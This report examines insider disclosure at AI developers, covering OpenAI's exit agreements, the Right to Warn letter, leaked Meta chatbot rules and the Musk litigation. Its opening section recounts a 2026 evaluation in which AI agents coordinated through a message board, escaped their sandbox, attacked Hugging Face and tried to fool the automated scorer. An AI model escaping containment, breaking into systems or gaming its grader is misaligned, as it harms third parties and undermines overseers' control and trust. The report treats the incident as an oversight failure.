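# Whistleblowing and insider disclosure at AI developers, and the policy demands attached to them

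## What insider disclosure is and why people ask for it

Insider disclosure at AI developers is the release of information or warnings about a company's systems or conduct by its current or former workers. It can be lawful or unlawful, signed or anonymous. Whistleblowing is a narrower term for telling specific facts about wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on them. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among them) that train the most capable AI models. The issue became public in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it. Open letters, leaks, dismissals and new laws have followed.

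Safety campaigners want employees to disclose more because a company left to police itself shares only what it wants to share, as Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Critics of insiders' warnings say they contain too few specifics. For instance, Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, as "vagueposting".

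### What employees can see

Employees work with models months before release, and with some that the company never releases. They read safety test results and records of what went wrong, and some of them sit in the meetings where managers decide to launch. Outsiders see only what the company publishes. An unusually well-documented incident from the summer of 2026 shows the difference.

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions on their own, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, found a route through it to the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company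 that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only, so nobody outside the company had any reason to know it existed.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and admitted it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

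Koch and his co-authors criticise OpenAI for this order of events. By the company's own chronology, that is only partly fair, since it could not have disclosed on 16 July what it had not yet worked out. But it had kept earlier warning signs internal. In late May, an internal team had watched an agent use the message board, and it had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's technical report. When OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, the response leaders did not know about the board, which their colleagues had seen more than five weeks earlier. They had the server rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

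Different people each had some of the information, but they had not put it together. Outsiders learned of it in August. Nobody can say whether an employee who raised concerns in June would have prevented the attack, though OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also let outsiders in. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on its premises. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also gave a different account of the motive. OpenAI had at first said that the models broke in to obtain the test solutions. METR found that the agents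 had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board, and that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, in order to fool it. (OpenAI's own account in August agrees, and adds that its scorer never made the check the agents were trying to get round.)

This was better than relying on the company's word alone, but OpenAI still controlled the terms. It set the dates that the investigators could examine and could strike any non-public information from their text. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. It said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions other than what METR had flagged. It also admitted that its wish not to deter other companies from such investigations had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own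 process for investigating the affair. OpenAI's staff could explain why nobody stopped the tests in June, but METR had no mandate to ask. METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Five things the press calls whistleblowing

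The facts so far have come from a victim, then from the company, then from invited guests, none of whom was a whistleblower. When employees do speak, journalists tend to use the word "whistleblowing" for at least five different acts.

- An internal complaint goes to a manager, a board or a company hotline. Nobody outside hears of it, and its value depends on whether the recipient does anything. If the team that saw the message board in May had pressed the matter with the heads of security, it would have been making one.
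- A report to an authority goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or another public body, usually in confidence. Such bodies can compel answers. In August 2026, Axios reported, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.
- A leak of documents is an unauthorised release of internal material, usually to a reporter. If the documents are genuine, readers can set them beside what the company said in public. But people leak product plans and office quarrels too, and the word covers those as well.
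- A public resignation statement explains why someone left. It need not contain a single fact that the company had kept secret. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a post setting out the broad view that AI could end humanity, the headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made him a "whistleblower".
- A collective open letter gathers signatures, usually for a change in the rules. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support group, lists the letter among its case studies in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, although it contains four principles for companies to adopt and no account of any particular test or incident.

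Even specialists use the term "whistleblower" loosely. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, apply it to a former OpenAI employee who described the company's use of copyrighted material, and to former colleagues who had spoken publicly about its attitude to safety. This loose usage does some harm, because readers expect a whistleblower to reveal a secret and feel cheated when they find an opinion. It may also lead employees to assume that the law protects what the person did, which it often does not.

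### The contracts

A non-disclosure agreement bars an employee from revealing confidential information, and technology companies routinely include a broad one in their hiring documents. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Either has more force when money is at stake. For example, people who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreements risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned).

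US courts give great weight to freedom of contract, but they sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide from an AI campaign group, tells employees that these agreements cannot stop them from reporting unlawful activity to the government, but also advises them to see a lawyer before making any disclosure that might conflict with one. This is sound advice, since employees cannot know beforehand how a court would rule and would have to be sued to find out. That uncertainty deters them from disclosing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* adds that an agreement can deter a nervous employee even if the company did not intend it to, because cautious lawyers draft broadly.

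Trade secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. A trade secret is information that has value because its owner keeps it secret, and an employee who wrongly discloses one can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Since 2016, a US federal statute has granted immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

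Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information confidential. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could obtain its secrets by hiring one engineer. A published description of a dangerous ability might also help others reproduce it.

### Whom the law protects, for saying what, and to whom

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which means firing or otherwise punishing someone for a disclosure. They mostly work after the fact. An employee who has lost their job can sue or file a complaint, and may win money or the job back. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. It has federal laws for particular industries and subjects, state laws of varying strength, and some protection from court decisions.

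The first is whom the law protects. Some statutes cover employees but not contractors or volunteers, which matters in AI because outside testers see a lot. The three researchers who went into OpenAI in July and August were not its employees.

Protection also depends on the content of the disclosure. Many laws protect only reports that the employer has broken a law or regulation. California's general statute is one of these, and it is the most important for AI companies because so many have their headquarters there. Other laws go further. Illinois, for example, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Both types of law usually allow for honest error. Under a reasonable-belief standard, an employee with good grounds for a concern is protected even if the concern is mistaken.

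Legal protection depends on the recipient as much as the content. A law may protect someone who reports to an agency or a supervisor, but not someone who tells a newspaper the same facts. A disclosure must meet all three conditions to be protected. If a member of the team that saw the message board in May had told the same facts to OpenAI's security chief, a state official and a reporter, the law might have treated each disclosure differently.

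### When the danger breaks no law

By late May, agents in an OpenAI test had reached the internet without permission, but it is hard to name a law that the company was breaking. The break-in at Hugging Face was still six weeks away. An employee who went to the authorities would have been reporting a quite possibly alarming failure of containment, but not obviously an offence. A statute that protects reports of illegal conduct would have given that employee little protection. The signatories of the 2024 letter had raised this problem in general terms, writing that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated".

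Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a harder case. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model can, with a little manipulation, be made to plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. Some US criminal laws are so broad that a prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster. Before one, it is unclear whether the company has broken the law or whether the law would protect an employee who takes the results to an agency. Bullock and Arnold compare this uncertainty to the case of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether such services were legal, and a generation of successors had appeared by the time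 the Supreme Court ruled in 2005. An employee with a worrying test result cannot wait years for the courts to settle the law.

The obvious remedy is to protect reports of danger as well as reports of crime, as Illinois does. But a law that protected every fear about AI would also cover a disgruntled engineer who disclosed trade secrets on the basis of a theory. Drafters therefore tend to require that the danger be substantial and specific, and to protect only reports made to officials or people inside the company. Both limits seem reasonable, but Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that they would probably leave highly speculative warnings, and anything said to the media, unprotected. Since 2025 California has partly adopted this approach for the gravest risks. Even a well-drafted law of this kind delivers its information to an official in confidence, so critics who want to see the evidence still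 can't.

### A test for demands

Insiders who speak up, and the people who take up their cause, usually want a company or a government to do something. Some demands make it much easier than others to check whether they have been met. A checkable demand names who must act, what they must do, by when, and what record would show an outsider that they did it. This four-part test is this report's own and is not a legal standard.

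The demand that AI companies "act responsibly" loosely names the companies but fails on the other three parts. OpenAI could say that it acted responsibly on 5 July, when it opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and had the server rebuilt, while a critic could say that resuming the tests was reckless. No document would settle this disagreement, because the demand doesn't define what would count as failure.

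"Publish test results before release" is a much better demand. The developer must act by the release date, and the publication itself is the record, so an outsider only has to compare two dates to check compliance. But the demand also needs to list the tests. Otherwise, a company can publish only the favorable results, and an outsider can't tell whether anything is missing.

A demand can also be checkable and still miss the danger. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the public would have learned nothing about it even if the company had published every test result for every product on time. To cover such cases, a demand would have to apply to models in internal use. It could, for example, require a developer to notify a named agency within a fixed number of days of learning that an agent had escaped its sandbox. Someone would then have to establish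 when the developer learned of the escape. OpenAI's deadline might have run from late May, 27 June, 5 July or 20 July, and until the company published its account, only its staff could have said which.

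## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose their shares if they refused. The public learned of this in May 2024, when former employees passed the paperwork to a reporter. OpenAI dropped the harshest terms within a week. In June a group of insiders asked OpenAI and other AI companies to promise a much broader right to speak.

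### What leavers had to sign

Most of the details come from documents that the news site Vox published on 22 May 2024. OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, which vests in stages. People in Silicon Valley generally treat vested equity as pay already earned, but OpenAI had reserved the power to take it back. In April 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handled its equity. Under those documents, employees who left would lose their vested equity unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. Another clause let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's holdings to zero.

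Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign a general release, which is a promise not to sue. OpenAI's release also contained a non-disclosure agreement and a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and employees who signed it received only the equity they had already earned.

In practice, people had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people gave in to the pressure to sign. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI answered that not signing "could impact your equity".

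When one former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be unable to sell it. OpenAI is a private company, so its shareholders cannot sell on a stock exchange. They have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges from time to time, and the incorporation documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part. Someone shut out of every tender offer might own millions of dollars in shares and never be able to sell them. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could do this and still truthfully claim that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

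Some pressure on departing employees is normal in the industry, but OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity went further. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called it "egregious and unusual".

### Why a ban on criticism reaches further than a ban on revealing secrets

The main clauses appear in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Departing employees promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". If they broke the agreement, they would be liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer. They also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever".

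Beth Barnes, who had signed the agreement and later became head of research at METR, explained in the comments that the ban on disparagement matters only for criticism based on public information, because a confidentiality agreement already prohibits any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company. For example, if a former employee thinks OpenAI released a model too early, confidentiality stops them from publishing the internal test results. It doesn't stop them from calling the safety report on OpenAI's website inadequate, but the non-disparagement clause could.

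The clause may have been weaker than it looked. Barnes assumed when she signed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she later received legal advice suggesting that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. She also thought OpenAI would only hurt itself by suing a former employee over a sensible remark about safety. But most people who receive such a document in their last week at work have a lot of money at risk and no legal advice of that kind.

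Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI was content or bound by contract. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, including some who had gone on to jobs assessing or regulating AI. It named Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The figure is a rough guess because it was based on an incomplete list of former staff, and several names were removed after those people reported that they had never signed.

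Commenters disagreed about how much this matters for regulators. One argued that people in such jobs avoid criticising individual companies anyway, so the agreement would hardly affect their work. Another replied that when an official feels compelled to criticise a company, a hidden personal incentive to keep quiet is a serious problem. The reply seems right to me about disclosure, because the public could have judged the conflict for itself if it had known about it.

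The post proposed a partial remedy: anyone free of the agreement should announce it, which would make the silence of the rest more telling.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted, he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that not much changed. He quit in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and refused to sign the exit papers.

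Sources differ on how much Kokotajlo stood to lose. The figure of roughly $1.7 million comes from Kokotajlo himself, who told the Times that it was the vast majority of his net worth. An encyclopedia article, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, gives approximately $2 million, which may be the same holding rounded up or valued at a different share price. Any valuation of private shares is an estimate. In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, who wanted donors to compensate him, Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity, but that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The lower figure is better to use because its origin is known.

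Early reports and Kokotajlo's own comments treated his equity, worth about $1.7 million, as lost, but by the end of May he had confirmed that he still had it. He had expected to lose it when he made the decision.

He explained in the same thread that he had refused because he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. The freedom he kept was fairly narrow. He was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could call OpenAI reckless but could not publish the internal evidence.

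### How the papers came out and what OpenAI withdrew

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful systems, both resigned. Leike's first public statement was only "I resigned". People speculated about what had happened, while former employees kept quiet. Piper (2024) offered an explanation for their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by Vox on 17 May. She had seen the exit agreement, which prohibited departing employees from even acknowledging that it existed.

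A spokesperson first told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources regarded this as a change of policy, and when she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been in any document.

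Four days later Vox published the documents, with Altman's signature on the ones that gave OpenAI its powers over equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that set out the 60-day rule. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before. The signatures make it hard to accept that nobody in charge knew, though they do not prove that Altman had read every clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

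On 22 May, five days after Piper's first article, OpenAI promised never to take away vested equity. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. The leak worked well because it was specific enough for anyone to compare the clauses with what Altman had said and see what OpenAI had to change.

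OpenAI still did not promise to let everyone take part in tender offers regardless of what they had signed or said. Its spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address agreements they had signed or statements they had made.

The release emails also varied. One commenter on the LessWrong post quoted an email in which OpenAI wrote that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before the equity threats began, reported an email that lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Barnes noted that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, so she was unsure what legal force an email had.

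When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release. That is weak evidence that OpenAI had left people out, because the secrecy clause still discouraged some former employees who had been released from saying so. One former employee described wanting to announce the release email, then realising that the agreement's existence was still secret. OpenAI gave permission when asked.

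### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The exit papers restricted what people could say in public. In July a separate allegation emerged that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, and on 1 July they wrote to its chair to urge swift enforcement. They relied on SEC rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

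The SEC was a clever choice for the complaint because the alleged offence was in the contracts themselves, so nobody had to prove that a model was dangerous. The drawback is that the SEC seldom discusses its investigations, so the public learns very little about what happens after a complaint is filed.

Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa who had campaigned against such agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August and requested answers by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations there had been and how they had ended.

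These are good questions because they make checkable demands, naming the company, the documents and the date. A copy of the new contract would answer the first. Grassley's request for it suggests that he had not seen one ten weeks after OpenAI announced the change, although his staff had asked for records twice in July. The weakness is that the answers would go to a senator's office, so outsiders would learn of them only if somebody published them.

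Whistleblower Network News reported that five other lawmakers, led by Senator Brian Schatz, had asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators. A week after Grassley's letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). The episode helped prompt a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

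### The letter of June 2024

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had come out on 4 June, between the leak and the news of the SEC complaint. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

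The letter's argument starts from the imbalance of information between AI companies and outsiders. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not expect companies to volunteer it, because companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they did not trust "bespoke structures of corporate governance" to solve the problem. OpenAI was the obvious example. The nonprofit board that controlled it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the board left.

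If governments do not supervise the companies and boards cannot, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But their contracts let them raise concerns only with the company that may be causing the problem, and whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defence".

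The argument is weakest where it moves from "employees know things" to "employees should be able to tell the public". Employees can be wrong or know only part of the story, and some of what they know would help a competitor or a criminal. The signatories partly accepted this. They agreed that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first try an anonymous channel once their company had an adequate one. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

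### Checking the four requests

All four requests are addressed to "advanced AI companies" in general, and none has a deadline, so each fails two parts of the test. Naming the companies and a date would have been easy. The requests differ more in what a company would have to do and in whether anyone could tell that it had done it.

- **No bans on criticism.** Companies should neither make nor enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk, nor punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". This is the easiest to check, because any leaver can show an outsider the contract. The wording about vested benefits is also well chosen, since it covers exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation of shares. But tender offers are private, and an outsider would probably hear of an exclusion only from the person excluded.
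- **An anonymous channel.** Companies should set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. An outsider could check from a published policy that the channel exists and that it reaches all three recipients. Whether it really hides an employee's identity is a technical question that someone independent would have to test, and the letter does not name an organisation that might receive the reports.
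- **A culture of open criticism.** Companies should support such a culture and let employees raise concerns with the public and others, provided that trade secrets are "appropriately protected". Nobody can check a culture from outside. A written permission to speak is checkable, but the exception could swallow it if the company decides what counts as a trade secret. It might well claim that a worrying test result is one.
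- **No retaliation for last-resort disclosure.** Companies should not punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". This is the boldest request and the hardest to check. The letter does not say who decides that a process has failed, and a company that wants to dismiss someone can usually find another reason.

Companies had most reason to resist the last request, because granting it would mean tolerating leaks. An employee who wrongly concluded that the internal channel had failed could publish something dangerous. But if employees can never go public, a company has less reason to take their internal complaints seriously. The signatories tried to address this by offering a trade in which a company that built an adequate channel could expect people to use it before they went to the press. The trade would have been much stronger with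 an agreed outside body to judge whether the channel was adequate.

The four requests concern who may speak. A company could have granted all of them without changing a model, publishing a test or delaying a release. They were still a reasonable place to begin if the signatories could not speak freely. Kokotajlo later proposed more concrete policies with Dean Ball, a policy writer.

### The complaint that the signatories revealed too little

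The letter gave reporters few facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. It found one specific complaint, from Kokotajlo, in the accompanying New York Times story. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did this without approval from a joint safety board, and that the board did nothing when it found out. Microsoft denied at the time that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model.

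Warren and Trahan nevertheless repeated the example in their August letter. The dispute shows that a second-hand allegation can achieve little without documents. Kokotajlo was reporting what others had told him and Microsoft had the records, so readers had to choose whom to believe. A regulator with the power to demand the board's approvals could have settled the dispute quickly.

Platformer also gave the signatories' best defence, that their agreements prevented them from saying more. The agreements did largely prevent them from disclosing evidence. OpenAI's concessions in May had lifted the ban on criticism for many former employees, but not the duty of confidentiality that people accepted on joining. The signatories also had little legal protection for giving test results to a newspaper. Former employees could now express alarm more safely than they could explain what had caused it, so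 their warnings were likely to be vague.

Platformer objected that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to particular products and decisions, and have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like in practice". Confidentiality agreements are a less effective defence against the second criticism, because they do not stop anyone from describing the tests that a company ought to run before a release, or from criticising a launch on public evidence. The signatories may have left these things out to keep 13 people in agreement, but the omission weakened the letter.

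Researchers who might criticise an AI company also face informal pressures, which remain even if the company deletes a contract clause. Barnes listed several. The company might become less keen to work with them, enforce its confidentiality rules on them more strictly, or make life harder for their colleagues. Some researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

More specific allegations followed on 12 July, when the Washington Post quoted employees who said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Senators raised the allegation with Altman within weeks.

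### What had changed by 2026

The request to end bans on criticism appears to have been the most successful, at least at OpenAI. The evidence, nearly all from 2024, consists of OpenAI's public statement and former employees' accounts of the emails they received. It suggests that OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement agreements, but it does not establish that the company gave up its discretion over tender offers, and it does not cover other companies.

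When the letter came out, OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that employees could already use an anonymous integrity hotline. This met only part of the signatories' request, which was for an anonymous channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. Outsiders need to see companies' whistleblowing policies to judge what they have set up since, and campaigners have had to press for access to them.

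In May 2024, OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism but made no other concession on the freedom to raise concerns more widely. California law has done more, with protections for warnings of grave danger that took effect on 1 January 2026. These meet part of what the signatories wanted, through legislation rather than a company's promise.

The same protections do not cover an employee who takes confidential test results to a reporter after internal channels have failed, which is the case the boldest request addressed. A promise from the company would also be hard to verify, since people can disagree about why it dismissed someone, as they have over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

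## Internal documents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI dropped its harshest exit terms within days in 2024 because reporters had the clauses and could compare them with Altman's statements. Three later sets of company documents reached the public. Reuters obtained a leaked copy of Meta's rules for its chatbots, a lawsuit by Elon Musk made public private messages between OpenAI's leaders, and someone gave the press a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

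### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the Reuters story of August 2025, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta allowed its bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example that Meta classed as acceptable, a bot praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Meta did not allow bots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It did allow them to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family if they added that the story was untrue.

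Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them, so the leak had some effect before the story came out. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to accept as it stands, because the document recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Senator Markey, who had previously urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, noted that Meta had repeatedly used children in its examples even though it officially bars them from its platforms.

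Meta would not provide the revised document, so outsiders could not verify the removal. Meta also left in place other passages that Reuters had questioned. A researcher could pose as a child to see how the bots respond, but the results would be poor evidence of what the rules allow because Meta, as Stone admitted, had enforced its policies inconsistently.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation within days. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, gave Meta until 19 September to produce all versions of the standards. He said he intended to learn who had approved them, how long they had been in effect and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), he also wanted documents establishing the "decision trail" for any removal.

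Hawley could ask for all this because he knew the document's title and that Meta had just edited it, which made his demand checkable. By contrast, Senator Brian Schatz's letter of 19 August asked for the maximum time that Meta felt under-18s should spend with its chatbots, which Meta could answer with an opinion (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). But as with Grassley's questions to OpenAI, the answers go to a Senate office and not to the public.

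Meta handed over some material and Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. Meta had already announced in late August, after 44 state attorneys general called for stronger protection of children, that it would also train its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content.

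The subcommittee held a hearing in September. In a second letter to Zuckerberg, dated 18 September, Hawley wrote that recent testimony had expanded the inquiry's scope (Hawley, *Hawley Letter to Meta*, 2025). He also demanded documents from other technology companies (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

In October Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The leaked rules were only part of the bill's background. The student news service Medill reported that Hawley presented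 it to the committee as a response to cases in which chatbots had groomed children and driven them to suicide. He also shared accounts from victims' families. Civil liberties groups complained that the wording was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

More of Meta's internal emails and messages came out through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who obtained them in discovery. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) covers a filing that became public in January 2026. According to the filing, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18. In March 2024, two employees discussed Zuckerberg's rejection of parental controls for the chatbots, and one wrote that managers had pushed back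 "stating Mark decision".

The filing came closer to answering Hawley's question about who had approved what, but it did not settle it, because the cited documents included no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote himself. One employee relayed his view that the bots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, but according to the summary of a February meeting, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed". The state's lawyers and Meta's spokesman both quoted the filing in their favour.

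In 2026 Meta also agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states, which included reforms to Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal*. The states' complaint was about social media and young people's mental health, a much older dispute than the one about chatbots, so the settlement should not be credited to the leak. Two months later nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for further legislation, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

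### OpenAI's records in Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission he had donated to support. There was no need to question whether the documents from the case were genuine, because the parties had a legal duty to produce them and each side could challenge the other's exhibits.

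*The OpenAI Files*, the best-known collection of material on the company's governance, appeared in June 2025. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled it from press reports, open letters, company papers and legal documents. Most of the material was already public, but the collection saves readers a great deal of searching. It predates the most informative testimony in Musk's case.

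Some of the founders' emails had come out in November 2024. In September 2017, when they were arguing over how to set up a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over a very powerful AI system, and told Altman that he and Brockman had not been able to fully trust his judgement. The email is awkward for both sides of the lawsuit because it shows that the founders were worried about both Musk's and Altman's power over OpenAI years before ChatGPT existed.

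Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that, as a board member in 2023, he had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board dismissed Altman that November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Much of the reasoning behind that statement was public before Sutskever testified. Helen Toner, a former director, described the board's reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, which reported that Sutskever had given directors documents about Altman's alleged lies.

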